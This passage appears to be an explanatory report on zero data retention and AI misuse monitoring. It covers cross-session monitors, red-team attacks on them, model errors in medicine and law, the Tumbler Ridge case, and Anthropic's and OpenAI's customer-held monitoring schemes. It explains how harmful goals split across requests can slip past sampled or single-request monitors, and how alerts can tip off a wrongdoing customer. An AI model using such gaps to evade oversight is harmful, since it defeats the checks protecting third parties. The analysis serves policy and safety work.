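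Six testers who knew exactly how the system worked then spent two months attacking it. Their attempts showed that linked monitoring also helps against ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variations of a method even when they change accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Extra text within one conversation helped at first but soon made little difference. This is some of the best evidence that a single-request check can't replace linked monitoring just by reading longer conversations.

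A provider may be able to detect a harmful goal split across several requests without knowing who sent each one. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that names, accounts and network addresses are all missing or unreliable. It trains one model to recognise pieces of the same harmful goal, even when they concern different subjects, and uses a second to avoid grouping innocent people who merely share an interest. The paper tests the system on goals that were not in its training data.

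| Study | What the monitor could see | Harmful cases caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | Current message | 78% | Up to 10% |
| Pramod and colleagues | Whole conversation so far | 96% | Up to 10% |
| Brown and colleagues | One session | 55% | 1.47% |
| Brown and colleagues | Related sessions from many accounts | 66% | 1.47% |
| Sun and colleagues | Earlier requests, without user details | Over 76% | Under 0.2% |

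The three studies used different material, so the figures in the table can't be used to rank their systems. Sun and colleagues report the lowest false-alarm rate by far, though even 0.2% would mean 2,000 false alarms in a million requests. Their system also has to store numbers that represent the meaning of every earlier request. A hospital with ZDR might reasonably ask whether numbers derived from a patient's notes count as stored content.

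All three teams relied on artificial attacks, and AI models wrote much of the material. Real attackers may be more or less careful than the simulated ones, and a real hospital's traffic is probably stranger than the innocent conversations in a test set. Providers could measure the difference on their own stored traffic, but they have not published results comparable to these studies'.

### Whether ZDR has hidden an attack

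No provider has publicly identified an attack that it missed because of ZDR. This offers limited reassurance, because ZDR removes most of the evidence that would reveal such an attack. The victim of a break-in can examine its own computers, but they may not show which AI model the attacker used. The customer whose account the attacker used may not have kept logs either.

A tip from outside would not always help. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that the company found after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic then did its own review and confirmed who was involved. With a ZDR account, it would have had an account record and some classifier results, but little or no text to check the tip against.

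The number of hidden cases may be small, because providers approve most ZDR customers individually and a hospital or bank is unlikely to be running an espionage campaign. The more plausible risks are a stolen key, a dishonest employee, or a software company with ZDR that resells access to people the provider has never met, and an approval process does little about any of these.

Anthropic has been inconsistent about how serious the danger is. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it called 30-day storage for its most capable models "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". In September it said it would give eligible customers ZDR on two of those models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, until it finished a system that monitors records in the customer's own storage. Anthropic may have judged that these customers were safe enough for a few months without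 monitoring that links their requests. It had also warned in August that the storage rule could damage its business if competitors did not follow, and within days OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR.

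## Medical and legal errors the provider no longer sees

A model can harm people without anyone misusing it. If it leaves a penicillin allergy out of a discharge summary, the family doctor may prescribe penicillin to a patient who could die from it. When a hospital or law firm turns storage off, the provider loses most of its chance to notice such errors. But providers usually don't look for them even when storage is on, so turning it off usually makes little difference.

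### Why an error looks normal

A discharge summary that omits a patient's allergy looks like any other, so a misuse classifier has nothing to flag. To find the omission, a person or program has to compare the summary with the notes and know that allergies belong in it. The same comparison will reveal a dose the model copied wrongly, but checking a dose the model recommended requires knowing the drug and perhaps the patient's weight and kidney function.

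An invented court decision may leave no clue in the request, because its name, court and date can all be plausible. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance dispute, two law firms filed a brief based partly on AI research. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the decisions cited did not exist. The retired judge handling the matter found the argument persuasive at first, and discovered the problem only when he looked up the decisions to learn more.

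Omissions are especially hard to spot because, as Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) write in *First, do NOHARM*, an incomplete answer from a trusted system "looks identical to one that is comprehensive". They tested models on 100 cases based on real questions from family doctors to specialists, plus variants of each, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from wrong advice in all six models it covered.

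### How often models get it wrong

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the model. Specialised clinical tools had the lowest rates. These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the scoring counted a step as omitted if the model only implied it. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's.

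*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found reasoning errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations, ranging from 1.7% to 26.7% across 17 models, though none was serious enough to harm a patient directly. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examined software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. More than 80% of the notes had no significant error, but a small number could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

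Evidence from clinics suggests that professionals often fail to correct an AI's errors. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI adviser in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. The adviser gave harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians followed it fully or partly in 59% of those, or nearly one in twenty of all encounters. Follow-up found no patient whom the advice had harmed.

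*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of legal research tools, found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support them, between 17% and 33% of the time. The tests date from 2024, so current products may do much better. But invented citations still reach judges. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions about them from around the world, many involving people without a lawyer. The database can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no such error.

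Better models will err less often, but the remaining errors may be harder to find. Wu and colleagues warn that doctors check less carefully when a system is usually right. A reviewer also has to read more summaries to find an error when one in 200 contains one than when one in ten does.

### What zero data retention takes away

Professionals catch some errors before they do harm, and patients, clients or opponents complain about others. Organisations can also find errors by checking a sample of outputs or comparing results across many customers. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider can still learn of errors in some of these ways, but not all.

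| How an error comes to light | What the provider can do by default | What it can do under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor or lawyer notices it | Learn of it if the customer reports it | The same |
| Someone complains | Look up the request for about 30 days | Ask the customer for a copy |
| Someone checks a sample of outputs | Draw the sample itself, if the contract allows | Ask the customer to do it |
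| Someone compares many customers | Compare stored requests, if the contracts allow | Compare only counts or scores it has kept |

Privacy modes make complaints only modestly harder to investigate if the customer keeps good records. A hospital that saves the notes, the summary, the time and the model's version can send the provider more than the provider's monitoring log would have held, and can remove the patient's name first. Without those records, the hospital can report only that a summary was wrong, for example that it omitted an allergy, and the provider can't tell whether the model left the allergy out or the hospital's software never sent it.

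The provider can still run public tests on every new model. Wu and colleagues publish theirs with a leaderboard and keep some cases private so that developers can't train on them. But the same paper notes that privacy rules limit AI companies' access to real clinical data, and all the models did worse when irrelevant details changed. A model might therefore pass the test and still struggle with one hospital's abbreviations.

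Providers could still find some of these errors by studying requests from customers who consent to storage. A hospital might let a provider study one department's requests by using the project settings that restore ordinary retention. But volunteers are likely to be large teaching hospitals with good records and staff to run the study, and a model that works well there could fail at a small rural hospital.

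Under ZDR, the provider can also still learn about errors from published court decisions. When a judge describes an invented citation, the provider can test whether its model still makes the same mistake. Medicine has few equivalent sources, since hospitals rarely publish accounts of errors in AI summaries.

### One update at twenty hospitals

Comparing errors across customers matters most when an error is rare and its rate changes only slightly. Suppose twenty hospitals use the same model for discharge summaries, and 0.5% of the summaries contain a serious error. The provider then updates the model, and the rate rises to 1%. Each hospital produces 500 summaries a week, and its staff carefully check 50 of them against the notes.

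One hospital checks 200 summaries in four weeks and would expect to find one error before the update and two after it. That difference is far too small to notice, because even before the update the hospital would find two or more errors by chance in about a quarter of four-week periods. After the update, it would find none in about one period in seven. Together, the twenty hospitals check 4,000 summaries in the same time and would expect to find 20 errors before the update and 40 after it. Chance would very rarely produce a rise that large.

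A standard formula gives the number of checks needed. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. It compares n summaries from before the update with n from after it, where

n = [1.645 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

Here, a is the old error rate (0.005), b is the new one (0.01) and m is their average (0.0075). 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 sets the chance of detection. The hospital would need about 3,700 summaries from each period. If it already knew its old error rate exactly, it would need only about 1,600 from after the update.

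| What is known about the old error rate | Checks needed after the update | One hospital alone | Twenty hospitals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the result of 3,700 earlier checks | 3,700 | 74 weeks | Under 4 weeks |
| The exact rate | 1,600 | 32 weeks | Under 2 weeks |

If the twenty hospitals pool their results, each needs to contribute only about 185 checks from before the update and 185 from after it. Delay matters because the faulty model stays in use. Together the hospitals produce 10,000 summaries a week, so the update adds about 50 faulty ones each week. That comes to about 3,700 over the 74 weeks a hospital working alone would need, compared with fewer than 200 if the hospitals pool their checks. The provider would probably replace the model before the 74 weeks were up, and a hospital working alone would then have to start counting again.

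Separate testing also produces more false alarms. If nothing had changed and all twenty hospitals ran their own tests at the 5% level, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would report a problem. The provider might therefore reasonably dismiss the first hospital that complained.

The calculation assumes that staff find every error in the summaries they check. If they found only half, the measured rate would rise from 0.25% to 0.5%, and they would need to check about 7,400 summaries from each period. The hospitals must also agree on what counts as a serious error, and a change in their patients could look like a change in the model.

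Pooling can also hide a local problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital. If the update doubled the error rate at only one of the twenty hospitals, the combined rate would rise from 0.5% to 0.525%, and detecting that rise would take about a million checks from each period. The group would need to look at each hospital's results as well as the total.

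Hospitals can pool their results without sharing any patient's notes, because each one has to report only how many summaries it checked, how many were wrong, and the dates and model versions involved. ZDR therefore doesn't rule out such comparisons, but someone has to organise them. The American Heart Association, a medical charity, already runs quality-improvement registries for hospitals, and its *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* presents this experience as a good basis for work on health AI.

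Hospitals can also check for the problem before using an update in patient care. If the provider lets customers stay on the old version for a while, a hospital can run both versions on the same past notes and have staff read only the pairs of summaries that differ in important ways. The gastroenterology review recommends treating each update as a formal change, with tests agreed in advance and a way to go back to the old version.

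### Was the provider ever looking?

Providers designed abuse monitoring to find abuse, so switching it off may do little to reduce the number of errors detected in hospitals. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists what the company looks for in ChatGPT, including threats, terrorism, weapons development and attempts to get round its safeguards. The company's reviewers judge whether someone has broken the rules or might commit violence, and their job doesn't include checking a dose against a patient's notes.

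OpenAI's business terms may also rule out a search for medical errors, because it could easily count as the kind of service improvement they prohibit by default. So in the twenty-hospital example, a provider with 30 days of stored summaries would probably have missed the rise in errors, even though it had all the text needed to find it.

This is a strong reply to the claim that ZDR has removed an existing check on medical errors, but a weaker argument about what providers could do in future. A provider could use a second model to compare all 10,000 summaries a week with the notes, instead of the 1,000 that the hospitals' staff check. Even if the second model were imperfect, its results might show that the error rate had doubled, as long as it made the same kinds of mistake before and after the update.

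Such a checker could also run under ZDR. It would read each request as the provider processes it and keep only a count, much as providers already keep classifier scores. The hospital would have to agree to the extra processing, and the provider would have to pay for it. The provider would also learn about failures that could embarrass it, so it has a reason not to look. A hospital that wants this service should ask for it in the contract, because leaving ordinary abuse monitoring on won't provide it.

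### Whether customers check for themselves

If the provider isn't checking for errors, the customer has to. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals used it to write discharge summaries for patients (34%) and to summarise a patient's chart when care passed to someone else (26%).

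National figures on how hospitals check their AI come from an older survey and cover predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. In 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored at least some of it after deployment, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey and reports that only 53% monitored most or all of their models. About a third did not consistently monitor their models or test them for accuracy or bias, and 28% of that group were already using generative AI.

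The real situation may be worse, because hospitals described their own practices and only about half of those invited replied. Generative AI is also harder to check, because someone has to read a summary to know whether it is right, while a hospital can compare a sepsis prediction with what happened to the patient. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), writing about heart and stroke care, also found that monitoring after deployment varied considerably.

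Hospitals can reduce the reading by recording signs of trouble that already appear in their staff's work. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* suggests tracking how often clinicians override a system, safety events, and changes in the kinds of patients the system serves. For discharge summaries, a hospital could count how often doctors add a missing allergy before signing. The count would miss allergies that the doctors also overlooked, but it takes almost no effort and could reveal a sudden change.

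Wu and colleagues also found that having one model review another's answer could reduce harmful errors, provided that a strong model had the final say. Combinations of models from different companies did better than combinations from a single company, probably because they made different mistakes. A hospital using models from two companies would have to send patient notes to a second provider, under a second business associate agreement (BAA).

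Checking the AI's output can use up much of the time the AI saves. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that tools with good average quality could still make consequential errors and need a lot of checking. A small hospital might reasonably decide it can't spare the time to check 50 summaries a week.

Comparable figures for law firms are much scarcer. Lawyers have the advantage of being able to look up a citation in a minute, and the opposing side has every reason to do the same. *Lacey* involved two established firms, which suggests that a firm's size doesn't guarantee that anyone will check. Errors in private work are likely to last longer. If the firm's assistant misses a clause in a contract, nobody may notice until the clause matters, perhaps years after any provider's log has expired.

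### Reports to regulators

Regulators could in principle pool reports of these errors, but most errors are never reported to them. US rules require hospitals to tell the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer within ten working days if a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death. Hospitals must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules usually don't cover general software that summarises notes, because it usually isn't a medical device. Even if they did, hospitals wouldn't have to report a missing allergy that a pharmacist catches before it harms the patient.

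American hospitals can also report accidents and near misses confidentially to patient safety organisations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. A 2005 law bars most uses of these reports in lawsuits. This may be the most practical way to pool reports of AI errors today, but it works only if staff recognise that AI contributed to a mistake. A doctor who reads "no known allergies" in a summary may not know that a model wrote it.

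The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These incidents can include a death or serious harm to someone's health. A provider can report only the incidents it knows about, and under ZDR it would depend almost entirely on hospitals to tell it that one of its summaries had harmed a patient. A hospital's contract could require the hospital to report such harm to the provider and specify what to include, such as the time of the request and the model's version.

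Judges provide much of the oversight of lawyers that regulators provide in other fields. They can fine a lawyer for an invented citation, refer the lawyer for discipline and describe the mistake in a public ruling. This exposes errors that reach a court, but not errors in the advice and contracts that make up much of a law firm's work.

### Signs that someone is in danger

Providers do look for signs that a user may harm themselves or someone else, so switching off monitoring removes more protection against these harms than against medical errors. The best-documented case involved an ordinary ChatGPT user whose conversations OpenAI could read.

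On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including five children at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers considered telling the police but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for doing so. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police.

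After the ban, she returned to ChatGPT with a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. It has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police, because a user may never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules.

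OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April, and the family of an injured girl sued the company for negligence (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

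The case gives only mixed support for storing records. Monitoring found the account eight months before the attack, and the reviewers could read what she had written, but they did not call the police. OpenAI now says it would decide differently. Under ZDR, a classifier could have raised the same alert, but the reviewers would have had little or no text to judge it by. They would probably have been even less likely to call the police, and OpenAI would have had less to give investigators after the attack.

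A proposed Canadian law would rely partly on checks that need no stored text. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, chatbot services would have to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt others, and direct the user to immediate support. A real-time classifier can trigger the interruption. A new commission would also issue guidelines on when to notify the police, a harder judgment that usually needs more context than one message. Companies would have to publish how often they notify the police, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The bill would not require them to monitor proactively for all harmful content.

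Hospitals need to plan for this themselves, because 32% of hospitals in Richwine and colleagues' survey offered patients a chatbot. If a patient tells a hospital's chatbot that she intends to kill herself, the provider normally knows only which hospital sent the request. The hospital may know her name, address and doctor, so it is much better placed to help. But with ZDR, and often without it, nobody will call her unless the hospital has built its own alert and keeps someone on duty to answer it.

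Requests written by professionals are different because the writer already knows about the danger described and has rules on when to break confidence. A psychiatrist's notes may describe a patient's violent thoughts, and a defence lawyer's file may contain a client's threats. American lawyers, for example, may generally reveal a client's secrets to prevent a reasonably certain death. A reviewer at the provider would know less than the psychiatrist or the lawyer, and could do harm by reporting a patient who was already getting treatment.

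## Monitoring stored records: from provider-held to customer-held

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring storage for its most capable models. A customer that wanted to use Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic, or the cloud company hosting the model, keep every prompt and answer for 30 days, even if the customer had zero data retention (ZDR) for all its other work. By late November, both Anthropic and OpenAI were offering an alternative, customer-held monitoring, in which the provider's software still searches stored requests but the customer stores them or holds a key to them. This alternative works well when a thief has stolen a hospital's credentials, because the hospital and the provider both want to catch the thief, but much less well when the customer is misusing the model.

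### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

The rule changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already stored the conversations of consumers and ordinary business customers. It affected only organisations that had ZDR, either directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic explained that Fable and the restricted-access Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against hacking and biological misuse, which allow Anthropic to sell it widely. Anthropic added storage as a precaution, to detect attacks that become visible only when software compares many requests. It later denied that it wanted the data for training.

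Customers could confine storage to one workspace or, on Microsoft's cloud, to a separate Azure subscription. The law firm could therefore have used Fable for its newsletter and an older model for its clients' contracts, although it would probably want Fable for the contracts.

By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored text. A reviewer could open a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after software had flagged it. Eligible organisations could also encrypt the records with their own key and receive a log of Anthropic's access to them.

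Anthropic says that the more than 100 customers it consulted generally accepted the safety argument, but that many in regulated industries still had difficulty with storage. A bank or law firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers, amend their contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Human review raised a separate problem because rules often determine who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. These organisations already employ people trained and cleared to read such material.

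Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of large American banks, spent months working with Anthropic. They discussed who would hold the data and the keys, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

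Storing records at the provider also puts many customers' secrets in one place. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dragos sent out nearly two million bait prompts and identified three breached AI providers. Someone tried stolen AWS keys within hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools that keep passwords and keys out of prompts, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger, and three breaches don't show how common such breaches are. But the danger doesn't depend entirely on storage, because an intruder inside a provider's systems could copy requests as they arrive. Moving the stored records to the customer would keep a month of old requests from the intruder, but not new ones.

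OpenAI announced its alternative in August, noting that some recent models came with storage requirements that many organisations could not reconcile with their obligations. Anthropic followed within two weeks. Thirty-day storage is still the default for all of Anthropic's covered models, and customers who choose the alternative must still store data that its systems can monitor, as The Stack pointed out. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstated the change.

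### How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19 and began rolling it out to API customers on September 22. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the American consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's published guide for customers who set up Private Safety Processing.

A request first goes through the same real-time checks as before. A safety classifier or a sampling policy may then send it to the new system. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft, set to expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy of the text.

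Software looks for patterns across related records. If it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, such as a serious hacking concern. OpenAI can use this to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't read the text of requests, even flagged ones. The exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse still applies.

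The system stores only the requests that the classifier refers or the sampling policy selects, so it can miss an attack whose pieces all look ordinary. Suppose an attacker splits a plan into five requests, the classifier refers none of them, and the policy selects one request in ten at random. The chance that the customer's storage holds at least two of the five is about 8%, and the chance that it holds all five is one in 100,000. If the policy instead selected one account in ten and stored everything it sent, the software would have all five pieces 10% of the time. These rates are invented, but the example suggests that OpenAI should sample whole accounts. OpenAI could also set the classifier to refer anything faintly suspicious, but the system would then store more patient notes and client files.

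OpenAI has published the technical white paper it promised for September, and its data guide refers customers to the paper's Appendix A for details of Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off". Under this arrangement, OpenAI may make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after notifying that customer in writing. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and nobody reviews them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, by contrast, OpenAI's staff may read flagged requests.

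A hospital that chose OpenAI because it stored nothing could therefore be notified that OpenAI was about to start storing its data. The hospital would still be protected from reviewers reading its records out of curiosity, but a court could order OpenAI to preserve the logs, as one did in the *New York Times* case. Customers who want ZDR with Private Safety Processing must set up their own storage, which avoids this problem as long as OpenAI lets them keep using it.

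### How Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. It was in public beta by November 24, when *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on it. EFS has three options that a customer can turn on separately: storing the records in its own cloud account, encrypting them with its own key, and ending human review by Anthropic. A hospital that is willing to let Anthropic store patient notes under a business associate agreement, but doesn't want Anthropic's staff to read them, might choose only the third option.

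With all three, Anthropic's system sends what the company calls "Sealed Safety Data" to the customer's own storage. Software analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities, signs of a stolen key, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

When the software detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or answers. According to Pogorelec, the customer's security team can collect the report from its own storage or through an API and add it to the system it already uses to track security alerts. The customer's staff then decide what to do.

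On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring software and the data never leaves that company's environment. Microsoft's version has not been released yet. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the records.

The arrangement also removes some features. Anthropic's API rejects new batch jobs under EFS, so the law firm could not submit thousands of contracts for overnight processing. Anthropic's hosted agent service doesn't run either. If the firm uses its own key with a covered model, it also loses structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format. Under ordinary ZDR, which Anthropic now calls "Legacy ZDR", the API would have accepted the batch and stored the contracts outside that arrangement. Rejecting the job is less convenient, but it makes the firm less likely to break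 a promise to a client by accident.

The rules on flagged content are less clear. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic keeps no copies once it has transferred the data to the customer, but Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged content may also apply to EFS. A customer should ask for a contract that says whether it does.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's system, with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS, all options on |
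|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | At Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's storage | In the customer's storage |
| How long | 30 days, longer if flagged | 30 days | A rolling window |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | OpenAI, and the customer if it chooses | The customer |
| Who can read it at the provider | Software, and approved reviewers | Software only | Software only |
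| What an alert reveals | Reviewers can open the flagged text | OpenAI sees category and severity; the customer gets the full alert | A report without prompts or answers |
| Who decides what to do | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |

### The temporary exemption

In September, Anthropic began offering eligible customers temporary ZDR, which now covers Fable 5.2 as well as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The offer did not include the Mythos models. Anthropic or the cloud company contacts customers it considers eligible, and others can apply through a form. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

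Anthropic limits the exemption to a customer's own internal business applications. The hospital could use it for discharge summaries, but probably not for a chatbot open to patients. The restriction is sensible because a hospital can identify an employee who sent a request much more easily than it can identify a member of the public. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend the exemption to their own business customers, on terms they agree with Anthropic. That weakens the restriction somewhat, because Anthropic must then rely on those companies to know who their users are.

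### The provider's software still reads everything

Anthropic says EFS combines the privacy of ZDR with the best available safeguards. That privacy depends largely on a customer-managed key, which the customer creates in a service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Anthropic, its systems send that service a request to use the key when they need to encrypt or decrypt the customer's data, and the customer's own audit log records each operation. The customer controls the key and can withdraw it.

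This protects against some dangers. An intruder who copied the stored files, or a curious employee, could not read them without access to the key. If a court ordered the provider to hand over the records, they would be unreadable without the customer's help.

But monitoring works only if the provider's software can open the records. A hospital's audit log might show that the software used the key 4,000 times on Tuesday, but not whether it only scored the patients' notes and discarded them or also sent a copy elsewhere. The promise that no employee can read the text therefore depends on how the provider has written its software and who can change it.

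Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's design entirely workable but hard for customers to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Hardware that proves which software is running could help, but the provider will regularly update its monitoring, so a customer who has checked one version will need some assurance about the next. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates among the challenges for such systems.

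The new arrangement may not matter much to customers whose main concern is human readers. Their requests already pass through classifiers on the way to the model, so having software check a second copy adds little intrusion. The change is larger for a customer that promised its clients that nobody would store their documents, because the arrangement creates a stored copy that did not exist under ordinary ZDR.

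Holding that copy creates legal duties. A law firm may have agreed to delete an opponent's documents on request, yet OpenAI's terms require it to leave the records untouched for 30 days. The firm can, however, check its own storage to confirm that the records have expired, which Tillman could not do in his dispute with Airbnb. If the firm expects a lawsuit, it may need to keep records longer than 30 days, and an opponent could demand them from the firm instead of the provider.

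Even when a European hospital holds the records, the provider decides what the software looks for, so one can still argue that it acts for its own purposes and needs its own legal basis under the GDPR. The argument is weaker, though, because the provider no longer keeps a collection of patient notes. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that such systems may help regulated organisations comply with the GDPR and HIPAA, depending on how the provider builds them and what regulators say.

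### Who investigates an alert

If a criminal steals the hospital's API key and uses it to plan break-ins at other companies, the hospital might have no record of those requests under ordinary ZDR. With customer-held monitoring, the provider's system writes them to the hospital's storage alongside those from its staff. The hospital learns of the theft, replaces the key and may have a record of what the criminal did. For detecting a stolen key, this arrangement is clearly better than ZDR, and arguably better than storage at the provider, because the hospital knows at once that its staff have no reason to ask about another company's servers.

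An alert without the user's text is less useful when that text would show the request was innocent. For example, a question from a hospital's poisons unit might trigger a warning about chemical weapons. The hospital's security officer would receive a report that described the concern but left out the question, and would have to find it in the hospital's records.

Investigating an alert could be hard for a hospital. According to Convective, OpenAI's key alone can't open a record if the customer has added its own. If opening a record takes both keys, the hospital can't open it alone either. OpenAI tells customers to investigate using "information available in their own systems", which for that hospital would mean its ordinary application logs. A hospital should test this before its first alert and keep those logs for at least as long as the monitoring records.

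The customer also needs people who can monitor the records. Large banks have security teams that investigate insider threats every day. A rural clinic may have one technician, who could reset a stolen password but couldn't judge whether a microbiologist's questions were dangerous. The clinic could hire an outside security company, but it would need another contract covering patient data, and outsiders would still be reading the notes.

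A law firm's security officer may not be allowed to investigate every alert, because firms that advise competing clients often bar most of their staff from a client's files. If an alert concerns a secret takeover, the officer may need the client's permission to read the request that caused it. The firm could appoint a lawyer in advance to handle such alerts, with authority to read any file but no role in the cases.

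If the hospital buys a summarising tool from a software vendor, the vendor is Anthropic's customer, so an alert might go to the vendor instead of the hospital. Anthropic says it is working to extend EFS to such products. The vendor's contract should state who receives an alert, how quickly they must pass it on and who can open the records.

Gogia thinks ZDR has only moved the burden of investigation to the customer. In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, he said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved beyond OpenAI's position, since its announcement describes flags going straight to the customer and mentions no requirement that the customer report its findings to Anthropic.

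### Appeals

OpenAI's staff can act against an account based on a category and a severity level. If they suspend the hospital's account because its toxicologists triggered alerts, the hospital can appeal and may choose to share the relevant text with OpenAI as support.

This puts customers with the strictest duties in the worst position. A software company can send the flagged code and probably have its account restored the same day. A defence lawyer who shares a client's file may breach confidentiality and could give an opponent grounds to argue that the client has lost privilege. The lawyer would have to get the client's consent, remove identifying details or do without the service. Tetali also lists appeals among the unsolved challenges.

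Some improvements would not require OpenAI's staff to read anything. The alert could include the customer's record number, so that the customer could at least find the right text. OpenAI and the customer could agree on an outside reviewer bound by professional secrecy, such as a lawyer for legal files or a doctor for patient notes, who would report only whether the use was legitimate. OpenAI could also promise to warn a hospital and give it time to reply before suspending it, except in an emergency. Waiting would do little harm in the ordinary case, where the alarm is false.

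Under EFS, the hospital has less need to appeal because its own staff decide what an alert means. But Anthropic's real-time classifiers can still block a request, and a toxicologist whose question is blocked may have no stored alert to dispute.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer assumes that the customer wants to stop the misuse. The customer usually does when a thief or a dishonest employee is responsible, but if its own management is responsible, the wrongdoers learn from the alert that the software has detected them and roughly what it detected.

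OpenAI's system handles this better, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can suspend the account. But it may be hard for OpenAI to know which customers to suspend. Suppose it sees serious hacking alerts about 100 customers. Staff at 95 of them were doing legitimate security work, three had a key stolen, and two were attacking someone. The three theft victims will report the theft and replace their keys. The 95 innocent customers and the two attackers will all say that their work was legitimate.

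OpenAI would then have 97 similar replies, two of them false, and no text to show which two. Suspending all 97 customers would cut off 95 innocent ones, while suspending none would let the two attackers continue more carefully. OpenAI could ask all 97 to share their records and treat a refusal as suspicious, but law firms with privileged files might also have to refuse. Under the 30-day rule, an Anthropic reviewer could read the flagged conversations and probably settle most of the cases in a day.

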